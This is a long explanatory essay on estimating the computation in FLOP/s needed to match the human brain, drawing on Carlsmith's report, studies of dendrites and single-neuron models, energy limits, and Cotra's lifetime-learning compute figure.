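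For learning, Carlsmith allows anything from less than 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, which keeps it within the same range. He doubts that the brain's other signals add much. Neurons release larger molecules called neuropeptides, for example, but these spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells, and a nerve terminal may need to fire about 400 times to release one packet. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each took as much compute to model, they would only double the total. One estimate puts a non-neuronal cell's energy use at about 3% of a neuron's, which suggests that glia do less of the signalling. Electrical synapses, where current flows directly between cells, might add more. They are rarer than chemical synapses, but a program may have to update them at every time step rather than only at each spike. With one-millisecond steps and one spike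 per second, they would take up most of the compute unless they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses.

Adding the budgets for synapses, firing decisions and learning gives 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith ignores the factor of three because the inputs are rough. He also admits that the three ranges aren't independent. He started from one FLOP per spike and then noticed that an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover many of the complications.

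The estimate depends heavily on counting spikes. Updating every synapse every millisecond, as an emulation does, would take at least 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, which is at or above the top of the range. Present-day hardware often does this kind of idle work. The chip company Cerebras has suggested that ordinary chips waste 50 to 98% of their multiplications in deep learning because many of the numbers are zero. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem that provides little evidence about the brain. That is reasonable for an estimate of what is sufficient in principle, but a computer bought today may need more FLOP/s than his count implies.

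### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

The functional method estimates the brain's compute without modeling neurons or synapses. A researcher finds a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measures how much compute the computer uses, and multiplies that by the size of the whole brain relative to that part.

Moravec used the retina. It sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres, and he treated the signal on each fibre as the result of detecting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the scene. From his experience with robot vision, he allowed 100 calculations for each detection and ten detections per second:

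1e6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 1e9 calculations per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives his figure of 1e14. Carlsmith compares the two by mass, volume, number of neurons, number of synapses and energy use, and gets factors from 1e3 to 1e6, which give 1e12 to 1e15 for the whole brain.

Moravec left out much of what the retina does. The retina can also anticipate the path of a moving object, signal that an expected flash has failed to appear, adjust to different light levels and suppress vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. More recent neural networks are trained to predict the actual spikes that the retina sends to the brain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one on salamander cells in 2019 that takes roughly 1e7 FLOP/s per output cell, assuming 2,500 cells can share one network. Batty and colleagues trained another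 on primate cells in 2017 that takes about 1e8. For a million cells, that comes to 1e13 or 1e14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling these networks up to the whole brain gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s.

Part of this difference comes from what each researcher tried to match. Moravec's programs did some of the retina's work, whereas the networks had to predict the timing or rate of its spikes. The networks may also be much larger than necessary. The salamander network needs about 2e10 FLOP/s to process 50-by-50-pixel black-and-white images. An image classifier that processes larger colour images ten times a second needs about half that, and it also identifies the objects in them. Carlsmith therefore takes the higher retina figures as only weak evidence that his main range is too low. The retina may also be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, because it probably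 learns less and has fewer feedback connections.

For the visual cortex, he starts with an image classifier called EfficientNet-B2. It uses about 1e9 FLOPs per image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so matching their pace takes 1e10 FLOP/s. His middle guess is that the classifier would have to be 100 times larger to reach a fully human standard, which raises the figure to 1e12 FLOP/s. He also guesses that the same job uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain by number of neurons. Dividing 1e12 FLOP/s by that share of the brain gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

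| Case | Classifier enlarged by | Share of visual system used | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10% of the visual cortex | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 100 | 1% of the visual cortex | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 1,000 | 1% of V1, its first stage | 3e16 to 3e17 |

Experiments partly support the comparison. Cadena and colleagues recorded from V1 in monkeys and found that features learned by an image classifier accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the neurons' responses to pictures. But in nearly half of the 307 neurons they recorded, the picture explained less than 15% of the variation in firing. The visual cortex evidently does much besides classifying pictures. In mice, for example, V1 activity also reflects the animal's movements.

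Carlsmith admits that the factor of 1,000 is essentially invented. He also doubts whether the share of the cortex has a clear meaning, and asks "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The result also depends on the task, since a program that locates several objects in a picture can use 300 times as much compute as this classifier. He concludes only that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 is probably not far too low.

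### Limits from energy and communication

The brain runs on about 20 watts. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

joules of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasing a bit leaves a computer with fewer states that it could be in, so its entropy falls, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3e-21 joules. Dividing 20 watts by this figure gives a limit of about 7e21 bit erasures per second for the whole brain.

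An ordinary FLOP combines two numbers into one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. A computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could therefore perform at most about 1e21 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Existing digital multiplier designs also erase bits in their intermediate steps, about 500 for each 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the limit to 1e19 FLOP/s.

This argument assumes that the brain computes by erasing bits, but it may not. Any computation can in principle be done in reversible steps, which preserve enough information to recover the inputs. Christiano gives the example of proteins that could multiply large matrices directly. If they did so reversibly, Landauer's principle would not limit how many multiplications they performed, and these would be just as useful for deep learning as ordinary ones. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he denies that the energy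 required to erase bits can by itself put an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to do what the brain does.

He still thinks a bound in this region is correct, because reversible computing requires extremely precise hardware and the brain shows no sign of such precision. Neurons are large, warm and noisy. A single spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The brain runs mainly on a molecule called ATP and can use at most about 1e20 of these molecules per second. Christiano would bet that the brain needs at least ten of them to do the work of one FLOP, so he is very confident that 1e20 FLOP/s is enough. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, is more cautious and thinks some processes in the brain could be close to reversible. Carlsmith sides with most of the experts he asked and thinks the tasks are very unlikely to require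 more than 7e21 FLOP/s.

Some of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the compute needed to emulate a brain exceed this limit, including their 1e22 FLOP/s for neurons with many compartments. These estimates are compatible with the limit because simulating a physical process numerically can take far more operations than the process itself performs.

Christiano also proposes comparing how fast brains and computers move information. He estimates that the brain sends about 1e11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 1e9 bytes per second over long distances. A V100 can move 10 times as much within the chip and 300 times as much between chips. He argues that, without other information about the two, the best guess is that the brain's computing power is also no greater than a V100's, or 1e14 FLOP/s.

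Storing one byte for every synapse would take the on-chip memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together can perform 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s. This estimate is thousands of times higher than the one from comparing communication, which is a good reason to put little weight on either.

### Why the range may be too high or too low

Modelling every neuron separately may be unnecessary. In local networks of thousands of neurons, one study found that activity varied along only about ten independent dimensions. Individual neurons are unreliable, so the brain may use a large group of them to represent a single quantity that a digital computer could store as one number. Carlsmith thinks this could make the compute actually needed much lower, and this was what he most wanted to investigate further.

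The brain also evolved under restrictions that engineers can avoid. It had to be made of slow cells that grow from the inside, fit into a skull, and develop from earlier brains without ever starting again with a new design. Carlsmith is sceptical of reducing the compute needed by leaving out the cerebellum, which has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about a tenth of its mass. A few people born without one have only mild difficulties, but others are severely affected, and some tasks, such as neurosurgery, probably depend on it.

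But some of the basic numbers could be too low. If neurons fire ten times a second on average, the top of the synapse estimate rises to 1e18. Textbook figures have been badly wrong before. Neuroscientists long accepted that glia outnumber neurons ten to one, but the true ratio is about one to one. Some cells in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, and a program that needed such short steps throughout the brain would take far more compute. Molecules at the synapse may also carry out complicated calculations when the brain learns, and dendrites may do so in determining whether a neuron fires.

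The many ways the estimate could be too low aren't independent, so their number is weaker evidence that at least one is real than it would be if they were. If synapses perform elaborate calculations that no simple model can replace, dendrites probably do too, and if simple models are good enough for one, they may well be good enough for the other. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger overall. He also notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of compute is enough than to show that it is necessary. One working program would show that it is enough, but showing that it is necessary means ruling out every program that uses less.

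### Carlsmith's probabilities and the experts he consulted

Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he gives less than a 10% probability to the tasks requiring more than 1e21. These probabilities are subjective, and they leave a substantial chance that the requirement lies between the two figures, which differ by a factor of a million. Ten V100s supply 1e15 FLOP/s and cost about $100,000 in 2020. By his central estimate, then, hardware fast enough to run a human-level system was already affordable in 2020, but no one knew what software to run on it.

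He consulted more than 30 experts, who disagreed. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, thought that integrate-and-fire models or something like them would capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing. Chris Eliasmith uses such neurons to build brain models that can recognise numbers and predict how a number sequence continues. Several others also expected models simpler than Hodgkin-Huxley to be adequate.

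Eric Jonas, by contrast, thought that active dendrites could conceivably require 10 to 100,000 times as much compute as a model that just adds up a neuron's inputs. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses when it learns. There are far more channels than synapses, so a compute budget based on channels would be much larger. Other experts declined to commit themselves.

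This group was not a representative sample, and Carlsmith suspects that the way he found people favoured those who expect low figures. Many of them told him that opinions on the question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, the tradition in which a scientist trained, or a wish for one's own research to be important. The popularity of simple models in neuroscience is also weak evidence, because researchers often choose models they can fit to their data and understand, whether or not those models would be enough to run a brain. Carlsmith considers dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty among the things that could raise the compute needed for firing decisions.

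## What studies of single neurons found, and what they cost in FLOP

Neuroscientists have known for decades that dendrites do more than carry current to the cell body. Even the passive electrical properties of a branch can make the combined effect of two inputs differ from the sum of their separate effects. Many dendrites also contain voltage-dependent channels that let them fire their own spikes. The NMDA receptor, found at many synapses, adds another nonlinearity because it passes much current only if neurotransmitter has reached it and the voltage nearby is already high. That current raises the voltage further, which lets more current through. As a result, a cluster of synapses active together on one branch can have a far larger effect than the same synapses scattered around the cell. The current also fades slowly, so the cell's response to an incoming spike depends on what arrived tens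 of milliseconds earlier.

To turn this into FLOP/s, someone has to write a program that reproduces a neuron's output and count its operations. The best-known count is based on a study by Beniaguev, Segev and London, published as a preprint in 2019 and in the journal *Neuron* in 2021.

### A deep network that copies one cell

The researchers trained artificial networks to imitate a simulated neuron, Hay's compartmental model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex. They sent random spike trains to the model's 1,278 synapses and recorded the voltage at its cell body and the times of its output spikes. The networks had to predict both, millisecond by millisecond, from the incoming spikes alone.

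The team searched thoroughly through fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer, and found none that fitted well. Temporally convolutional networks did better. Each unit in these networks applies the same set of weights at every time step to the last few dozen milliseconds of its inputs. Good fits required five to eight layers. One network with seven layers of 128 channels each (a channel is one such set of weights) predicted the voltage with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts and accounted for 94.6% of its variance. The networks also did well on inputs very different from those in training.

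The seven-layer network predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9911. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For cells that rarely fire, AUC can be high even when most of the predicted spikes are false. A cell that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for each one with a spike, so a network that wrongly predicts spikes in just 1% of the silent ones will predict about ten false spikes for every real one.

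The team then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 128 units could now copy the cell's input-output function, so most of the difficulty had come from that one type of receptor. Although the function had become much simpler, simulating the cell in full would have taken nearly as much compute as before, because it still had all its compartments and most of its channels.

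### Multiplying by a hundred billion

Carlsmith estimated what the seven-layer network would cost to run, and the study's lead author told him that the estimate looked about right. Each channel in the first layer has a weight for each of the 1,278 inputs at each of 35 time steps. In the other six layers, each channel has a weight for each of the 128 channels below it at each of 35 time steps. The multiply-adds per simulated millisecond are therefore

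1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million for the first layer
6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million for the rest

which comes to about 9.2 million, or roughly 10 million. A multiply-add is two FLOPs and a second has 1,000 milliseconds, so the network needs about 2e10 FLOP/s. For 1e11 neurons, the total is 2e21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 for matching what the brain does.

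2e21 FLOP/s is about twice the Landauer limit for 8-bit FLOPs on the brain's power supply, so the brain can't be doing that much arithmetic itself, at least in the way a computer would. The figure is the compute needed to imitate neurons with one kind of network.

It also assumes that every neuron in the brain needs as much compute as a large pyramidal cell. But 80% of neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which are tiny and have only a handful of inputs. Applying the pyramidal cell figure to only the other 20% gives 4e20.

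Nobody knows how well Hay's model represents a living cell. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, does not think it is obvious that compartmental models like this one capture everything a neuron does, because they also simplify. If they leave out something important, a network that copied a real cell might have to be larger. But a smaller network might be enough for the brain's tasks, because this network had to match the voltage and the timing of individual spikes, and those tasks may not depend on either that closely.

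Beniaguev and his co-authors describe the size of their network as an upper bound. They thought a much smaller network might exist and released their data so others could look for it.

The network also ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it copied. Some of a speed-up like that can come from hardware that suits one program better than the other, but the network also needs fewer operations. It takes 2e10 FLOP/s, while a very rough estimate for simulating one of Hay's cells is 1e13 FLOP/s. An emulation of a brain made of such cells could therefore use several hundred times less compute by replacing the compartments with trained networks, if only the spikes the cells send matter. The study thus found a way to simulate a brain with less compute, although many readers took it to mean that brains need more compute than expected. But the reduction applies to cells whose synapses stay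 fixed. An emulation that could learn would also need rules for changing the network as the synapses change, and nobody has estimated how much compute those rules would take.

### Smaller models of pyramidal cells

Earlier studies had also approximated detailed neuron models with simpler ones. Carlsmith lists a 2003 study in which Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to predict the output of a detailed pyramidal cell model across widely varied inputs. The two-layer network explained 94% of the variance, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. In 2018, Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of a simulated pyramidal cell from layer 2/3, nearer the surface of the cortex, while it received inputs like those in a living brain. A model that summed the inputs and applied a single nonlinearity to the total was more than 90% accurate.

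These numbers are similar to the 94.6% from the seven-layer network, but Poirazi's network predicted how often the cell fired, whereas Beniaguev's predicted when it fired. The inputs matter too, because some dendritic nonlinearities appear only when nearby synapses are active at about the same time. A cell may therefore behave almost linearly under one kind of input and very nonlinearly under another. A better comparison would test a smaller network on the same cell, with the same inputs and the same standard of accuracy.

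Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) built the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, described in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. They used Beniaguev's data and took an AUC of 0.991 as good enough. They suspected that convolutional networks need millions of weights because their structure is badly suited to the task. A convolutional network has no memory of earlier steps, so it has to process the recent inputs again at every step. The ELM neuron instead stores a small set of memory values, each of which fades at its own rate. At every step, a small network with one hidden layer takes the inputs and the old memory values and calculates how to update the memory.

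This model reached the standard with about 53,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network and 266,000 for an LSTM, an older type of network with a memory. Spieler and colleagues then made use of the cell's shape by adding up neighbouring inputs along each branch and passing only the branch totals to the hidden layer. This version, Branch-ELM, needed 8,104 parameters, and an even smaller one needed 5,329.

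The convolutional network uses each weight in one multiply-add per millisecond. The brain totals below assume that the other models do the same, and that each of the 1,278 synapses in the ELM models needs another multiply-add for its signal to decay.

| Network that copies the same simulated cell | Parameters | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 1e11 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, seven layers | About 10 million | 2e10 | 2e21 |
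| LSTM | 266,000 | 5e8 | 5e19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 1e8 | 1e19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 2e7 | 2e18 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 1e7 | 1e18 |

A better choice of network cut the estimate by a factor of about a thousand in two years, without any new facts about the cell.

The count could fall further, because it charges for every synapse in every millisecond whether or not a spike has arrived. If the synapses on a branch share one rate of fading, a program can keep a running total for the branch and do work for a synapse only when it receives a spike. The smallest model has 45 branches, 15 memory values and 30 hidden units, so what remains is about

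(60 × 30 + 30 × 15) × 2 = 4,500 FLOP per millisecond

where 60 is the number of branches and memory values together. That is about 5e6 FLOP/s per cell and 5e17 for the brain, five times the top of Carlsmith's range. No one has built this version, and the calculation is only as good as its assumption about fading.

The small models also help explain what makes the cell complicated. Spieler and colleagues found that accurate predictions needed 10 to 20 memory values, while traditional simple models use one or two. Memories lasting around 25 milliseconds helped most. Removing the hidden layer made the predictions much worse, so the cell combines its inputs nonlinearly. Within a branch, though, simply adding the inputs was almost enough for accurate predictions.

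Branch-ELM was built using knowledge of which inputs were neighbours on the simulated dendrite. A researcher studying an unfamiliar cell would not have this information, and accuracy dropped when it was left out. All these models have nearly identical AUCs, but they differ more clearly in how many true spikes they detect at a low false-alarm rate.

### What a tree can compute cheaply

There is a general reason to expect dendrites to be cheap to model. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that most dendritic computation amounts to adding up groups of inputs and applying a nonlinear function to each sum. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinearity. A model without dendrites adds the inputs and applies one nonlinearity at the cell body:

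1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

Now divide the inputs among ten dendritic subunits of 100 inputs each. Every subunit adds its inputs and applies a nonlinearity, and the cell body adds the ten results and applies another:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The second neuron can compute things that the first can't, and it uses 11% more FLOP. Each subunit adds 11 FLOP, ten for its nonlinearity and one for adding its result at the cell body. Because the inputs arrive on a branching tree, there can't be more nonlinearities than inputs. Even at the extreme, 1,000 subunits add only 11,000 FLOP, about eleven times the original count.

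Each of the convolutional network's 128 first-layer channels receives all 1,278 inputs, which no real dendritic branch does, and that layer accounts for more than 60% of the network's arithmetic. Branch-ELM avoids much of this arithmetic by following the structure of the dendritic tree.

The argument has a gap because it compares two models that both process all of their inputs at every step, while Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts only spikes that arrive. Suppose that 1,000 synapses each receive one spike per second. On average, one spike arrives per millisecond, which takes one FLOP. If a program also has to recalculate 100 dendritic subunits every millisecond, they take 100 × 11 = 1,100 FLOP, so the neuron needs about a thousand times as much compute.

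At 1,100 FLOP per millisecond per neuron, 1e11 neurons would need 1.1e17 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations need about the same for neurons without dendrites, and Carlsmith had already allowed for those equations at the top of his range. A thousand subunits per neuron would raise the total to 1e18 FLOP/s.

Real neurons may have far fewer subunits. Stephen Baccus, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, recalled estimates of around five. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review, reports that a simulated human cell from layer 2/3 could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. An NMDA spike is a burst of voltage that occurs on a branch when clustered receptors open together. If each place that can produce one counts as a subunit, modeling the human cell takes 275 FLOP per millisecond, which scales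 to about 3e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

A few other findings favour simple models. Some dendritic channels seem to cancel the weakening of distant signals, so the cell body receives something closer to a plain sum. In 2019, a group led by Songting Li reproduced the effect of interacting inputs by adding one extra current to a model without dendrites. However, active dendrites can send signals back out along the tree, which the toy calculation ignores. Druckmann was not persuaded by arguments from small dendritic networks, although several other experts were sympathetic.

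### Dendrites in living animals

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from simulations. Direct recordings from dendrites in moving animals are hard to make, but the few that exist suggest that dendrites are very active. Jason Moore and colleagues reported in 2017 that dendrites in rats fired five times as often as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep and ten times as often during exploration. They suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of neural tissue's energy use. Carlsmith reasons that if this is right, the spikes must be important for something, because energy is scarce.

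Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* describes a study from Attila Losonczy's laboratory, published in *Science* in July 2026. The researchers recorded voltage from the dendrites and cell bodies of single neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, while mice ran on wheels through virtual environments in search of rewards. In familiar places, the dendrites' activity mostly matched the cell body's. When the researchers moved the reward, the cell body adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept traces of the old pattern. In a new environment, some dendrites began to represent the new location before the cell body did, and the cell body caught up only after repeated exploration.

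Losonczy says that dendrites "dramatically expand" the computational capacity of a neuron. His results rule out the idea that dendrites are passive cables, but they don't show how many FLOP/s it would take to replace one. Like any process inside a cell, a dendrite affects a task only through the signals its cell sends, either right away or later through learning. The mice's dendrites diverged from the cell body mainly when there was something to learn, which suggests that at least part of the compute needed to replace them should be counted as compute for learning. A program could represent a trace of an old location with a handful of stored numbers per branch.

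Human neurons may be more complex than those of the animals used in most experiments. A study by Ido Aizenbud, Daniela Yoeli and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the 2021 paper, found that human cortical neurons have more complex input-output functions than those of other mammals (Hebrew University, 2026). They attributed the difference to the shape of the dendrites and to nonlinear synapses. If the number of NMDA spikes is a good measure of complexity, human and rat cells differ by about a factor of two, which matters little when estimates range over several orders of magnitude.

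Recordings of large groups of neurons point the other way. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, asked how much of a neuron's activity one can predict without letting its inputs interact at all. His model is the kind of unit that early artificial networks used:

P(neuron is active) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Each x is 1 if another neuron is active and 0 if it isn't, each w is a weight, b sets how active the neuron is by default, and σ converts the result into a probability. Lynn shows that this is the most random model that matches the neuron's average activity and its correlation with each input separately, so any activity it predicts can be explained without special combinations of inputs. For example, if a neuron responded only when exactly one of two inputs was active, the model would explain none of its activity.

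In the mouse hippocampus, the model explained over 90% of the variability of a typical neuron from the activity of 214 others. It explained 91% from 108 others in the visual cortex, and 62% from five others in the roundworm *C. elegans*. In the hippocampus, it also predicted all but 0.15% of the correlations among three neurons at a time.

These units need very little compute. The hippocampal recordings divide time into 30-millisecond windows, so a unit with 214 inputs needs about 7,500 FLOP/s, and 1e11 of them need less than 1e15 FLOP/s. The seven-layer network needs more than two million times as much. Both model how a neuron's activity depends on its inputs, but the network has to predict spikes to the millisecond for whatever random input the experimenter chooses, while Lynn's unit only has to predict activity in 30-millisecond windows during the animal's normal behaviour.

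Lynn's study shows that activity during these behaviours has a simple statistical structure, but it can't show that one of the model's units could replace a real neuron without changing the animal's behaviour. The model's inputs are the recorded neurons that best predict the target, and these need not be connected to it. Two hippocampal cells that both respond to the same spot on a track will predict each other well, whatever their dendrites are doing. Lynn acknowledges that the weights may reflect shared influences from neurons outside the recording.

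### Predicting a neuron and using one

A neuron isn't necessarily as powerful as the network that copied it, although headlines about the 2021 study often treated the two as equal. Something may take a powerful machine to predict and still be unable to do that machine's job. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which meteorologists need a supercomputer to forecast but nobody can use to run a spreadsheet.

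The same gap appears in the number of adjustable parts, with roughly 10 million weights in the convolutional network and 1,278 synapses in Hay's cell. Changing the weights can make the network compute an enormous variety of functions, and copying Hay's cell is just one of them. Learning may also change where the cell's synapses are and how its branches behave, but it is hard to see how that would give the cell anything like the network's range.

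To find out what a neuron can do, researchers have to give it a task. Beniaguev's team proposed teaching a real layer 5 cell to classify handwritten digits. Carlsmith agreed that if a neuron succeeded at a task thought to need a very large network, this would be strong evidence that simple neuron models miss a lot. Paul Christiano told Open Philanthropy that he was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could classify the digits.

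In *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, Jones and Kording (2020) modeled a neuron abstractly, as a binary tree in which every unit computes a weighted sum of two inputs and applies a simple nonlinearity. Pixels from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, enter at the tips, and the answer comes out at the root. Since a neuron either fires or doesn't, they had the model choose between two digits, using the pair that a linear classifier distinguished least accurately.

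| Model | Accuracy on the digit pair |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier, standing in for a neuron without dendrites | 87.5% |
| One tree | 92.2% |
| 32 trees that share the same inputs | 96.4% |
| Fully connected network the size of the 32 trees | 97.0% |

Nonlinear branches helped, and so did connecting each input in several places, but the benefit varied with the task. In telling apart two handwritten letters, one tree raised accuracy from 58% to 85%, and 32 trees reached 98.5%. On two classes of small colour photographs, 32 trees scored 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The best results repeated each input more times than real neurons seem to, since Jones and Kording cite evidence that an axon typically makes about four synapses on a target neuron. The trees were also trained with standard machine learning methods, which a neuron may have no way to carry out.

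This matters to a forecaster because it took so little compute. The 32 trees have 65,504 parameters, so classifying an image takes around 130,000 FLOP. Ten images per second would take 1.3e6 FLOP/s. Even if all 1e11 neurons in the brain did such a task at that speed, the total would be 1.3e17 FLOP/s, close to the top of Carlsmith's range.

More recent studies use realistic cell models. Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, derived a learning rule from the physics of current flow in dendrites. Their simulated neurons learned computations that usually require a network, just by changing the strengths of their synapses. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) uses a method called TwinProp to train a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell. TwinProp uses a deep network that reproduces the cell's behavior to the millisecond to calculate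 how a small change to any synapse would affect the output. It then adjusts the strengths of the synapses and their positions on the dendrites. The trained cell was much better at classifying natural images and sounds than models without dendrites. Removing its NMDA receptors or collapsing its dendritic tree made it markedly worse.

The same cell also learned exclusive-or (XOR) and 10-bit parity. XOR means responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single artificial neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum cannot do this, because if each input is enough to reach the threshold by itself, the two together must reach it as well. Parity extends the problem to ten inputs, and the cell must report whether an odd number of them are on. A single artificial neuron cannot do this either, but a program can with nine elementary operations. Solving a problem that an artificial neuron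 cannot solve shows that a biological neuron is more capable than that unit, but the problem may still be trivial for a computer.

Living neurons show some of these abilities too. Techno-Science's *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected* reports that researchers at several French laboratories used lasers to release the neurotransmitter glutamate at chosen points on isolated neurons. The cells succeeded in responding only when inputs representing shapes coincided with inputs representing colours, which a weighted sum with a threshold also can't do. In human cells, the main dendrite that rises toward the brain's surface can fire a calcium spike when either of two pathways is active but not when both are, much like XOR. None of these experiments comes close to having a living neuron read digits, so the test that Beniaguev's team proposed is still open.

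If neurons really are this capable, an engineer could build complex units or use a larger number of simple ones. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) compares the two approaches using networks of ELM neurons, whose number and complexity can be varied separately. Adding neurons improved the networks, and so did making each neuron more complex, but with a fixed number of parameters the best networks had an intermediate number of neurons of intermediate complexity. A network can therefore use fewer neurons if each is more complex, up to a point. The 2e21 figure takes the number of neurons from the brain and the FLOP for each one from a deep network, and it would be a poor idea to assume that an AI system needs both.

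Dendrites may also solve a learning problem that computers don't have. In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, Petrovici (2026) argues that separate compartments let a neuron hold several pieces of information at once, including signals about its own errors. This would let each synapse learn from local information alone, through a biological form of gradient descent, the method that trains artificial networks. If much of the dendritic machinery serves this purpose, computers already have a substitute. The usual training algorithm computes the error signal for every weight in a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network forward, and a trained model in use doesn't need that pass.

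### Which rate goes up

On Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a faithful copy of a brain takes 10,000 times more compute if it has to include the dendrites than if it can leave them out. Trained networks take less compute than simulating the neurons' compartments directly. A brain's worth of Hay's cells takes very roughly 1e24 FLOP/s to simulate directly, 2e21 with the convolutional network and 2e18 with Branch-ELM. These figures assume that the copy only has to get the spikes right and that something else handles learning.

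Complex dendrites raise the estimate of the FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks only if a machine must reproduce the output of individual neurons to about the millisecond. In that case, the best evidence from models of the layer 5 cell implies roughly 5e17 to 2e18 FLOP/s, five to twenty times the top of Carlsmith's range. The figure would be higher if a living cell is much more complicated than Hay's model. If firing rates are enough, or if a program can do a circuit's job without modelling its cells, complex dendrites give no reason to raise the estimate.

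## The compute used in a human lifetime of learning

A person who cannot speak at birth may be practising medicine or writing software thirty years later. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a child, training it would take about as much computation as a person's brain performs while they grow up.

Cotra gets a total of 1e24 FLOP by multiplying 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's compute rate, by 1e9 seconds, her figure for the time an intelligent person takes to get from infancy to peak productivity. Carlsmith's full range of rates gives totals from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. Counting from conception would barely change the total, and leaving out sleep would reduce it by only about a third.

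Energy is another way to measure a lifetime of learning. *More than MACs* (2025) counts the whole body's 100 watts, because the entire body may help gather the information a person learns from. At that rate, 25 years of life take about 22,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly the energy needed to train an AI model with 10 billion parameters. The brain alone uses about a fifth of that energy. But this comparison changes whenever chips become more efficient, even if children and training methods stay the same, so it can't replace a total in FLOP.

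### What learning adds to the rate

Multiplying the rate by the length of a childhood makes little sense unless the rate includes the compute used for learning. Carlsmith's rate does include it, because learning a new task is one of the tasks a brain can perform. Nobody knows which rules the brain uses to change its synapses, so he collected several candidates and estimated how much compute each would need.

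Hebbian rules are the simplest. They strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the cells on either side of it, sometimes together with a signal for reward. One version is

change in weight = learning rate × sender's activity × receiver's activity × reward

This takes three multiplications, plus an addition to update the weight. Carlsmith gives 3 to 5 FLOPs per update for Hebbian rules. If about 1e14 spikes reach synapses every second and each one triggers an update, learning takes 3e14 to 5e14 FLOP/s. Over 1e9 seconds, that is at most 5e23 FLOP, half of Cotra's total.

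| Learning rule | How it works | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | Adjusts a synapse according to activity on both sides | 3 to 5 FLOPs per update |
| Node perturbation | Makes random changes and keeps those that bring reward | Less than twice a static network |
| First-order gradient descent | Follows the slope of the error | About twice a static network |
| Benna and Fusi's synapse model | Gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds | Perhaps 2 to 30 times a static network |
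| Second-order gradient descent | Also takes account of how the slope changes | Far more, and rising steeply with network size |

A static network is one whose weights never change. The figure of two for first-order gradient descent assumes that sending the error signal backward through the network takes about as much compute as running it forward. If the backward pass takes twice as much, as people usually assume for artificial networks, the figure is three.

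A learning rule that needs little compute per step can still need a lot over a lifetime if it takes many steps to learn. Blake Richards, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, thought that people learn from less data than node perturbation would need. Benna and Fusi's model uses more compute per step, but it may solve a problem with memory. Synapses that change easily lose old memories, while rigid ones can't store new ones, so the model gives each synapse variables that change at different speeds. When another group added 30 such variables to every synapse of an artificial network, the network took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

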